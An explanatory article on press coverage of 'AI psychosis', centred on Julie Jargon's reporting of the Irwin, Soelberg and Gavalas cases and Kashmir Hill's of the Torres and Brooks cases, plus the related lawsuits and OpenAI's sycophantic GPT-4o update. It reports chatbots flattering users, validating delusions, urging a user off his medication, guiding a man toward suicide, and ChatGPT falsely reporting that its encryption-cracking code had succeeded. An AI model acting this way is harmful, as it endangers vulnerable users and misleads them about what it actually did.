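# Julie Jargon's reporting and the press debate over "AI psychosis"

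## How chatbot delusions became a news story

The press and the public use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for delusions or breaks with reality that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Reports of such cases began reaching a wide audience in spring 2025. Most involved ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In these reports, people came to believe that they had a divine mission, had made a great scientific discovery or were the target of a conspiracy, and their chatbots agreed with them. Some lost jobs or marriages, some were hospitalized or jailed, and several died. Julie Jargon of The Wall Street Journal and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported many of the best-known cases.

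Jargon came to the subject by covering families rather than the AI industry. For years she covered restaurant and food companies such as Starbucks and Kraft, according to her author page at the Journal, *Julie Jargon*. In February 2019 the paper gave her a column on technology and families. She joined the technology bureau but was to write mainly for the Life & Arts section, according to the paper's announcement, which Roush (2019) reprinted in *Jargon becomes WSJ's tech and families columnist*. In the column, now called Family & Tech, she wrote about the effects of TikTok and Instagram on teenagers and then about chatbots. This background was useful because parents and spouses were often the first to notice a chatbot delusion.

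### The terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. It is a symptom that can have many triggers, and Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, listed drug use, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and conditions such as schizophrenia for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence. In *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, a Time magazine explainer by Hart (2025), the psychosis researcher James MacCabe pointed out that people with delusions take them for reality. A manic episode is a period of abnormally high mood and energy with little sleep, and it can include psychotic symptoms. These states overlap in the reported cases. A man who stays up all night typing plans to save the world may be manic, delusional or both,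 and a newspaper reader usually cannot tell which.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training probably explains part of it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a large body of human writing. The developer then has people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and trains the model to give more answers like those. If people pick the agreeable answer more often than the accurate one, the model becomes more agreeable. People also rate answers one at a time, so the ratings don't measure how a month of such answers affects someone. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had tested chatbots as therapists, offered a similar account in Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025). In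 his view, the model tends toward the response that people will, on average, choose over the alternative. He added that companies have commercial reasons to keep users talking.

Approval can explain why chatbots agree with users, but not why so many of these conversations turned to prophets and awakened machines. Miles Klee, a culture writer at Rolling Stone, suggested on the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* that these themes come from the training text, which includes scripture and a good deal of fringe spiritual writing. A delusional spiral results when a user and a chatbot build on each other's false claims over a long exchange.

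### The first reports, May to July 2025

Later coverage kept citing Klee's early report, "People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies," which Rolling Stone published at the start of May 2025. Jones (2025) linked to it in a post that first appeared on a Whitworth University site on May 5. One of Klee's sources, whom he called Kat, had agreed with her second husband to base their marriage on facts and reason. Klee told KQED that the husband changed beyond recognition within weeks of starting to use a chatbot. By the end he feared spies and claimed access to mind-blowing secrets. Klee contributed the recurring plot, in which the chatbot casts the user as a chosen one. His evidence for Kat's story was largely her account of her husband's conversations with the chatbot.

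Maggie Harrison Dupré's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), published by Futurism in the first half of June, drew on interviews with users' relatives and friends, some of whom supplied screenshots of the conversations. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could reach secret CIA files with his mind. Dupré showed the material to psychiatrists at Stanford and Columbia, who judged the replies harmful. She also noticed that ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, kept conspiracies going from one session to the next. In the exchanges she read, these conspiracies included the names of real friends and family.

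Dupré's article also referred to a 2023 warning in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, where the Danish psychiatric researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued that chatbots might fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He thought the delusions could come from the mismatch between the feeling of talking to a person and the knowledge that a chatbot is not one. He published this hypothesis before any of the press coverage, when there were no public cases to test it on.

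Hill's first report, *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (The New York Times, June 13, 2025), opened with Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, and then described two other cases. One was a mother of two who came to see a chatbot persona as her true partner, and whom police charged with assaulting her husband. The other was Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, whom police shot and killed in April. Hill had far more text to work from than earlier reporters because Torres gave her a transcript of more than 2,000 pages covering a single week. She also reported tests of the technology, including one in which Vie McCoy of the research firm Morpheus Systems gave 38 AI models prompts that suggested psychosis.

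Hill's article also describes an experiment relevant to the theory that training chatbots for approval makes them flatter users. Micah Carroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues studied chatbots optimized for engagement by having them talk to fictional users. The chatbots behaved normally with the great majority of users but were manipulative with the most vulnerable. One told a fictional former addict that a little heroin would be fine if it helped him work. Fictional users are a weak substitute for real ones, but the result suggests how a product could look safe in ordinary testing and still harm a small group.

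On the day Hill's article appeared, the technology blogger John Gruber complained that it showed ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but offered "zero evidence" that the chatbot had caused them (Gruber, 2025). The dispute over cause has continued ever since.

Futurism published two more reports before the end of June. One was about people whom ChatGPT had told to stop taking psychiatric medication. The other, on June 28, described involuntary commitments and jailings, and extended the coverage beyond OpenAI by including a man who had been talking to Microsoft's Copilot. In July, Jargon reported her first case, that of Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism. He believed, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a scientific breakthrough, and he ended up in hospital.

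The coverage helped produce more coverage. Hill wrote that technology reporters at the Times had been getting messages from users whom ChatGPT had told to alert the press. The husband in her second case confided in a friend, the friend posted about it on Reddit, and Taylor's father was among the many who answered. Futurism's stories included a request for tips. Jargon later heard about one of her cases from a local resident and about another through her reporting on the first. A rise in published cases is therefore poor evidence that the total number of cases was rising, though the cases themselves are no less real.

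### August 2025

Sam Schechner, a Journal technology reporter in Paris, heard that large numbers of ChatGPT conversations might be on the open web, and his colleague Sam Kessler, a data reporter, collected them. In a study published in early August, they went through thousands of public chats and found dozens with delusional features, according to Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. In one exchange of nearly five hours, ChatGPT helped a user invent a new physics around "The Orion Equation". When the user wanted a break because the idea was driving them crazy, ChatGPT replied that great ideas had often come from outsiders. The Journal also spoke to the Human Line Project, a support group that had collected 59 cases by then, according to Slashdot's summary.

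On August 8 Hill and Dylan Freedman published their analysis in the Times of the conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Toronto man. Longreads recommended it as a close look at how a long exchange goes wrong. The Times had the transcript of one identified man, whereas the Journal had many chat logs but knew little about the people behind them.

At the end of the month, Jargon and Kessler published *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (The Wall Street Journal, August 2025), about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The article extended the coverage to a victim who had not been using the chatbot.

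### Lawsuits and research, late 2025 to late 2026

From autumn 2025, much of the news came from lawsuits. In November, Jargon and Schechner covered a group of cases in *Lawsuits Allege OpenAI Encouraged Suicide and Harmful Delusions* (The Wall Street Journal, November 2025). Jargon also reported on the wrongful-death suit that the estate of Soelberg's mother brought against OpenAI. That article, carried by Ben's Bites, included the first public comments from the mother's grandson. Court filings give reporters names, dates and quotations from chat logs, but a plaintiff's lawyers choose the quotations, and the allegations are unproven until a court has tested them.

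Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (2025) examined OpenAI's handling of the problem and reported that for a time the company did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In late December, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) described what psychiatrists were seeing.

In January 2026, former users, including Brooks, told their stories on Michigan Public (2026). On March 4, Jargon (2026) reported in *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* that a father was suing Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. The article moved her reporting from ChatGPT to a second large chatbot and seems to be her latest major piece on the subject.

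Meanwhile, researchers were producing material that went beyond individual families and lawsuits. Later in March, Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) covered an analysis of delusional users' chat logs, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs. In June, her *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026) covered design features that may feed delusional spirals.

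New cases also kept coming. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gathered accounts from users in mid-2026. In September, Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) described a suit Michael Lines filed against OpenAI in July. Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania and a suicide attempt, and that it kept going after he told it he feared he was delusional.

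### The Journal's claim to have been first

The work by Jargon, Schechner and Kessler was a finalist for an Online Journalism Award for technology reporting, in the large-newsroom category. In its entry, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Journal describes its August study of public chat logs as the "first mainstream-reported deep dive" into AI psychosis.

Taken literally, that claim is wrong. The New York Times is a mainstream newspaper, and Hill's June article had appeared there about eight weeks earlier, with three detailed cases, a very long transcript, a test of 38 models and comments from outside experts who had read some of the exchanges. Futurism is arguably too small to count as mainstream, though its June reports covered more families than Hill's did. *Incident 1106* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, groups four reports by Futurism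 and the Times, all published before Jargon's profile of Irwin.

Earlier reporters had relied mostly on people who came forward or whose relatives did. Schechner and Kessler searched conversations that nobody had sent them and found the same themes, which is decent evidence that the pattern existed beyond the cases brought to reporters. It is weak evidence of how common the pattern was, because people whose chats end up on the open web are not a representative sample of users. In its entry, the Journal goes further and treats the similarities as a sign of a possible risk in the chatbot's "basic programming". That may well be right, but McCoy's test, which the Times had already reported, is more direct evidence because she gave every model the same prompts.

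The entry is also less precise than the journalism it promotes. It credits Jargon and Kessler with finding "dozens of hours" of Soelberg's social-media content, but their article cites nearly 23 hours of video. It calls the Soelberg case the first known killing linked to a chatbot, while the article said only that it *appeared* to be the first documented *murder* involving a troubled person who had been talking extensively with one. The difference matters because the Times had already reported a killing linked to a chatbot, the police shooting of Alexander Taylor.

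### Where the label came from

The Journal's entry also attributes the phrase "AI psychosis" to "professionals", but the phrase traces back to Reddit. On May 9, 2025, DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They're Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025) reported on a thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis" that was spreading on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where users described loved ones with spiritual delusions. Someone may well have used the phrase earlier, but this is the use the press picked up. In June, both Dupré and Hill quoted "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" as something people were saying online.

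Futurism then shortened the phrase to "ChatGPT Psychosis," which it put in quotation marks in its June 28 headline. In the article, psychiatrist Joseph Pierre accepted the term while stressing the delusions. By August 5, Hart was treating "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" as interchangeable, informal shorthand. "AI psychosis" became the more common term over the following months, perhaps because cases involving Copilot and later Gemini made a label that named one company's product seem too narrow.

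"AI psychosis" was never the only term in use. Klee told KQED that he had come to prefer "AI delusion" after talking to a psychiatrist. In July 2026 a lawyer with cases involving ChatGPT and Character.AI used "AI psychosis" in an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), then corrected it to "AI-facilitated delusions". The American Psychological Association's magazine still put the phrase in quotation marks when it covered the subject that September in *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026).

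## Jargon's cases: Irwin, Soelberg and Gavalas

Jargon had different material for each of her three main cases. For Jacob Irwin, she had several weeks of his chats and his family's cooperation. Stein-Erik Soelberg was dead, and she and Kessler worked from videos he had chosen to post. For Jonathan Gavalas, she had transcripts and the complaint from his father's lawsuit against Google. The material beyond the chats matters a great deal because chat logs rarely show whether the user was already ill.

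### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, a 30-year-old in Wisconsin, worked in IT for local governments and law-enforcement agencies and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for a few years, mostly to troubleshoot computer problems. Jargon reported in *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (The Wall Street Journal, July 2025) that in March 2025 he began discussing a side interest with it, a propulsion system that would let a spaceship travel faster than light. He asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory, and by May it was telling him that the theory was sound.

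Irwin repeatedly raised doubts during May, and ChatGPT answered them with praise. When he told it that it sounded like a "hype man", it replied that his achievements were history rather than hype, and offered to switch back to "RationalGPT". When he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, it answered that crazy people don't stop to ask. After his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, suggested at his birthday party that something might be wrong with him, he told ChatGPT, which replied that she thought he was "spiraling" when he was really "ascending". He was sleeping and eating little. When he asked whether he was unwell, ChatGPT wrote, "No. Not by any clinical standard." It added that he was not delusional but in a state of "extreme awareness".

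On May 26, two days after his birthday, Irwin acted aggressively toward his sister, and his mother took him to the emergency room. Doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms and noted delusions of grandeur. He entered a mental-health hospital, signed himself out a day later against medical advice, and soon returned for 17 days. In late June he had another manic episode and spent a few more days in the hospital. He also lost his job.

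Jargon interviewed Irwin and his mother and read all his exchanges with ChatGPT from May 1 onward. The exchanges are very good material for the weeks before the crisis, but they begin well after the first conversations about faster-than-light travel. They therefore can't show how ChatGPT came to endorse the theory or whether Irwin's mood was already rising when it did. A breakup late in 2024 had also left him in a bad state. Jargon's account suggests that he had deleted ChatGPT from his phone by the time of the June episode, in which case the mania could return without the chatbot. Irwin told her that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. This is plausible, but he was judging with hindsight.

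### The chatbot's "confession"

While looking for an explanation, Gajdosik found hundreds of pages of flattery in her son's chat log. Without mentioning his condition, she asked ChatGPT to "please self-report what went wrong". It generated a fluent apology, including statements that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode" and should have kept reminding Irwin that it was a language model without beliefs or feelings. Jargon wrote that the bot "fessed up", and the headline described ChatGPT as admitting its part. Hill had reported in June that Torres obtained a similar "confession".

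The media critic Parker Molloy objected the day after the Journal sent subscribers a notification about ChatGPT's "stunning moment of self reflection". In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, published in her newsletter, The Present Age, she argued that the model had produced text resembling an analysis of wrongdoing when asked for one, and that this was neither reflection nor admission. The linguist Emily Bender made the same point in a post evidently about the same story, writing that ChatGPT "can't admit anything, nor self-report".

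They are right about this. The prompt from Gajdosik, Irwin's mother, assumed that something had gone wrong, and a request for faults is likely to produce an apology. The model also keeps no record of why it produced its earlier replies, so its account of them isn't evidence in the way a person's might be. The apology probably came from the same tendency to agree that had produced the praise for Irwin's theory. If she had asked what had gone well, ChatGPT might have written an equally fluent answer.

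Molloy also thought the framing let OpenAI avoid blame. She wrote that when a car's brakes fail, reporters investigate the manufacturer and don't print an apology from the car. But she called the underlying work "excellent reporting". She valued the detail that Irwin's worst exchanges came in May, after OpenAI had announced in April that it was rolling back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. She also valued a remark by Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, who told Jargon that there had been evidence for years that sycophancy was a safety risk. He thought companies were trading off work on the problem against shipping new models.

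Molloy overstated Brundage's remark by calling it a smoking gun. Brundage had left OpenAI the year before, and he was describing priorities across several companies, not a particular decision about the model Irwin used. The timing is better evidence, since it shows the rollback had not fixed the problem for at least one user.

Irwin asked in plain words whether he was ill, passed on his mother's worry, and got reassurance in each exchange that Jargon quoted. Readers can check this in the log without relying on ChatGPT's later apology. The apology may still be slightly useful for judging OpenAI's explanation. Andrea Vallone, a research lead on the company's safety team, told Jargon that such conversations were rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. But ChatGPT could describe a possible manic episode once somebody asked about the conversations. This suggests that unfamiliarity was not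 the whole problem, although the question had strongly hinted at the answer.

### The search of public chat logs

Jargon described Irwin's log as reading like an elaborate role-play, but she knew he had taken it literally because he told her so. Schechner and Kessler did not have users' explanations of the public chats they studied that summer. They analyzed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that appeared online between May 2023 and August 2025, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*. The Journal then reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and judged that dozens had delusional characteristics.

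In one exchange of several hundred queries, ChatGPT said that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and that the user was a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra. In another, from late July, it predicted that the Antichrist would unleash a financial apocalypse within two months.

The "dozens" came from the small part of the collection that the reporters selected for length and reviewed closely, so the figure can't be treated as a share of all 96,000 chats. A large fraction of the long chats followed the same pattern. That fits the idea that long conversations are riskier, but testing it would take a similar review of short ones.

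It is also hard to know what the users believed. The Journal wrote that they "appeared" to believe ChatGPT's claims. That caution was sensible, since some may have been writing fiction or trying to provoke strange answers. One Slashdot commenter suspected this. Another replied that they would probably have agreed if a close friend had not become convinced that he had awakened several AI systems and was solving hundreds of open problems a day.

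The same week, OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT had failed to recognize signs of delusion. Anthropic said it had changed its chatbot's base instructions so that Claude would point out flaws in users' theories rather than validate them.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg, 56, had worked for Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink but had been out of work since 2021. After a divorce in 2018 he moved in with his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. On August 5, 2025, police discovered that he had killed Adams, who was 83, and himself.

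In the months before, Soelberg had come to believe that people in the town, an ex-girlfriend and his mother were plotting against him. In the conversations that Jargon and Kessler read, ChatGPT almost always agreed with him. When he uploaded a receipt for Chinese food, it claimed to find references to his mother and a demonic symbol. He thought a printer he shared with his mother was detecting his movements. ChatGPT told him to unplug it, move it to another room and watch how she reacted. When she got angry, it suggested that her response fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

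Like Irwin, Soelberg asked whether he was losing his mind. Suspicious of the new packaging on a bottle of vodka, he told ChatGPT to say if he was crazy. It replied that he was not, and that the bottle fitted a covert attempt to kill him. He also asked it for an assessment, explaining in a video that he wanted the opinion of an objective third party. ChatGPT produced a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his delusion risk "near zero". He called the chatbot Bobby and came to believe that it had a soul. A screen capture he posted appears to show a description of Bobby's clothes and smile saved in ChatGPT's memory.

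OpenAI told the Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. Jargon and Kessler did find that it suggested emergency services after he alleged that his mother and her friend had put a psychedelic drug in his car's air vents. But ChatGPT also replied "I believe you" and said that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse. Calling emergency services might have brought a man with a delusion of being poisoned into contact with someone who noticed his condition, but the suggestion also treated the poisoning as real. His mother's estate later alleged that ChatGPT never suggested a mental-health professional, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*. That allegation is compatible with what the Journal found, but it conflicts with OpenAI's statement if the company meant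 mental-health professionals.

The Journal did not have the full chat log, which might settle the matter. Jargon and Kessler relied on nearly 23 hours of Soelberg's videos, 72 pages of police reports, public records and interviews. Soelberg chose which chats to film and had little reason to post replies that contradicted him, so the videos can't show how often ChatGPT did so. They also don't explain the killing. According to Collins and colleagues, the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete history.

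The police reports make it harder to blame ChatGPT for Soelberg's illness. They begin in late 2018, about four years before ChatGPT's release, and record alcoholism as well as suicide threats and attempts. In December 2024 he told a childhood friend that he had a "connection to the divine", and he ended the friendship when the friend would not accept this. Jargon and Kessler found that his chats became increasingly delusional only in May 2025. He had been posting comparisons of chatbots since October 2024, so an earlier influence is possible. Still, there is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT made his suspicions more detailed, and directed some of them at his mother, than that it caused his illness.

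### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas, 36, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company in Florida. He started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as writing help, according to his family's complaint, which Bloomberg Government summarized in *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). He was estranged from his wife. He died by suicide on October 2. About two weeks later his father, Joel, found chat logs on his son's computer that came to 2,000 printed pages.

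Jargon drew on the father's complaint and on chat transcripts, and she identified the source for many of the exchanges. In the transcripts, Gavalas first told Gemini about his marriage and received sympathy. They then discussed whether AI could be sentient. When he asked about safety guardrails, Gemini assured him that safeguards would keep it from harmful behavior. The transcripts also contain several reminders that Gemini was a large language model taking part in fictional role-play, but the scenario resumed after each one.

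Much of the story's most dramatic material comes from the complaint, in which Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini called his son its husband and invented missions to obtain a robot body for itself. One mission allegedly sent him, armed, to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The family says he had instructions to leave no witnesses, but no truck arrived. On October 1, according to the complaint, Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code that didn't work.

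Jargon could again quote the transcripts for the final day. Gemini told Gavalas that becoming a digital being would mean the "true and final death" of the man he was, and then set a countdown. He repeatedly expressed fear and worried about his family. Gemini agreed that the explanation he would leave them was "a cruelty", but suggested he leave them notes and videos. In their last conversation, it told him a couple of times to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline.

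Google replied that Gemini had "clarified that it was AI" and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". A spokesperson also described the conversations as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. The transcripts partly support Google. They include the reminders, and "many times" may be accurate for the full two months, since Jargon's "couple of instances" of crisis advice covers only the last conversation. But the reminders and referrals did not stop the scenario. Role-play is also a poor description of what Gavalas was doing by late September if he really drove to the storage facility, as Jargon reported he told Gemini he had. His father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, argued that the real addresses strengthened Gavalas's belief, since an empty lot might have made him suspicious.

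Unlike Soelberg, Gavalas had no documented history of mental-health problems, which makes his case the more worrying of the two. But that information comes from his family, who are suing, and Jargon cited no medical records or police reports comparable to those in the Soelberg case. Gavalas could also have had an undiagnosed illness, or developed one for the first time at 36.

It is also unclear whether Gavalas or Gemini started the romance. The family alleges that Gemini adopted a persona he had never requested, while Jargon reported that he named the chatbot Xia, and both may be true. The family dates the change in tone to his first use of Gemini Live, the voice version. He told the chatbot it was "kind of creepy" and "way too real". Jargon cited researchers in Germany and Denmark who had theorized that voice could further blur the line between people and chatbots. This case alone can't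 test that idea, particularly because Gavalas's marriage was failing at the same time.

### The lawsuits

Irwin sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on November 6, 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers. His lawyers petitioned to group his case with others. Their petition, which accompanies the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes his injuries as "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts. The hospital had diagnosed a manic episode, a different condition. The petition also lists wrongful death among Irwin's claims, presumably a copying error, since he is alive.

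First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in the same court on December 11. Its case is unusual because Adams never used ChatGPT. The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, approved the release knowing this. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits in its statement to the Associated Press.

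On February 3, 2026, a judge ordered that 12 ChatGPT cases be coordinated, including Irwin's, the Adams estate's and Allan Brooks's. OpenAI supported the move and the Adams estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers and warned them to work together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI's liability was still unresolved late in the year, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

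Soelberg's own estate has a separate federal case, in which its representative, Emily Lyons, blames ChatGPT for his death and his mother's. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, but he refused on April 13, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

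Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in San Jose on March 4, 2026. Edelson, his lawyer, also represents the Adams estate. The family wants damages and an order requiring Google to add suicide safety features to Gemini. The court assigned the case to Judge Virginia DeMarchi and scheduled a first case management conference for June 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v. Google LLC*. No court appears to have ruled on liability in any of the three cases.

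## Hill's cases and sycophancy as a safety failure

Kashmir Hill's two best-known subjects, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, survived and gave her their chat logs, so she could compare what ChatGPT wrote with what each man remembered believing. Jargon could do this only for Irwin. Hill and her colleagues at the Times later investigated how OpenAI had built and released the model behind these conversations.

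### Eugene Torres

Torres, 42, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, when he was fragile after a difficult breakup, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that people live in a computer-generated world. According to Hill's June article, ChatGPT responded with a question about whether he had ever felt reality glitch. He replied that he hadn't really, but that something about the world did seem wrong to him. ChatGPT's answers grew longer and more rapturous, and soon described him as one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them.

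Torres came to believe that he could escape the false world by unplugging his mind. He told ChatGPT which drugs he took and asked how to unplug. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with other people, and he complied. It also told him that he could fly if he truly believed it. He estimated that he chatted for up to 16 hours a day while still going to work. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain the break.

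A safeguard may have worked briefly. About five days in, Torres wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then "magically deleted". ChatGPT attributed the message to "the Pattern", which gave him a reason to ignore it.

Torres eventually became suspicious when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and ChatGPT's ideas for raising it failed. When he told it to stop "gassing me up", it replied that he had been supposed to break. It then wrote, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It said that it had done the same to 12 other people and that Torres was the first to survive and demand reform. It told him to alert OpenAI and the press, including Hill.

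Hill also quoted Jared Moore, the Stanford computer scientist, on this exchange: "It's just still being sycophantic." Torres had begun to suspect that he was being deceived, so ChatGPT gave him a story of deception in which he was again the central figure. The Journal's headline on Irwin, by contrast, presented a similar passage as an admission. Hill's wording was not perfect either, since she wrote that the bot "offered an admission", but she explained in the same article why readers shouldn't believe it. Torres had not accepted that explanation, and when Hill published, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect.

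### Allan Brooks

Brooks, 47, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical breakthrough that did not exist. In August 2025, Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the conversation for The New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

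Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi on May 6, after his son showed him a video about it. When he remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where accurate answers began to give way to flattery. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world.

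From then on, ChatGPT kept to the storyline. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors because their next words depend partly on the conversation so far. In a scene about an earth-shattering theory, advice to get some sleep would fit poorly. ChatGPT, which Brooks had by now named Lawrence, urged him to warn security agencies that his formula could break encryption. When hardly anyone replied, it told him that people were silent because the findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

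Memory across chats may have contributed to the delusions. OpenAI had introduced it in February, and Hill and Freedman noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase at about the same time. The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI was also changing the model that spring.

ChatGPT then kept Brooks from discovering the truth by faking results. He wanted proof, so it wrote programs to crack encryption. When they made little progress, it reported success. It also claimed it could work while he slept. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined the material for the reporters, said that a language model asked to verify something will often "just cheat". Testing can expose a bad idea that a chatbot has praised, but Brooks, who had not finished high school, could not tell that the test result was false.

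Google's Gemini, which he used at work, helped him out of the delusion. He described the whole discovery to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. ChatGPT conceded this only after a long argument. Hill and Freedman attribute Gemini's answer to its receiving the fantastic claims all at once, in a new conversation.

They also had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continue the conversation from various points, and both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. This is good evidence that the problem was not unique to OpenAI. But each time, the reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages from a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges, and the excerpts included ChatGPT's own replies. The test therefore shows that other models would reinforce an existing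 delusion, but not whether they would have led Brooks into one after he asked about pi.

Hill and Freedman ran the test through the API, the interface for software developers, because it let them insert earlier messages. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) later found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app.

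### The April 2025 update

Days before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

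An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6. Changing the weights can therefore favor flattery even when users' ratings stay the same and nobody at the company has asked for it.

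OpenAI said in its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Brooks would probably have given high ratings to many of the replies that harmed him.

Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, November 2025). They reported that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate updates on some of its users. Those users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. Users mocked it, and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

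OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt that the model was slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' account makes the release harder to excuse.

OpenAI told the public that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, called GG, was also sycophantic, and Altman had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Torres, Brooks and Irwin all had their worst exchanges in May, so they were probably talking to GG. It seems to have done more harm than the version OpenAI withdrew, which was the default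 for only a few days.

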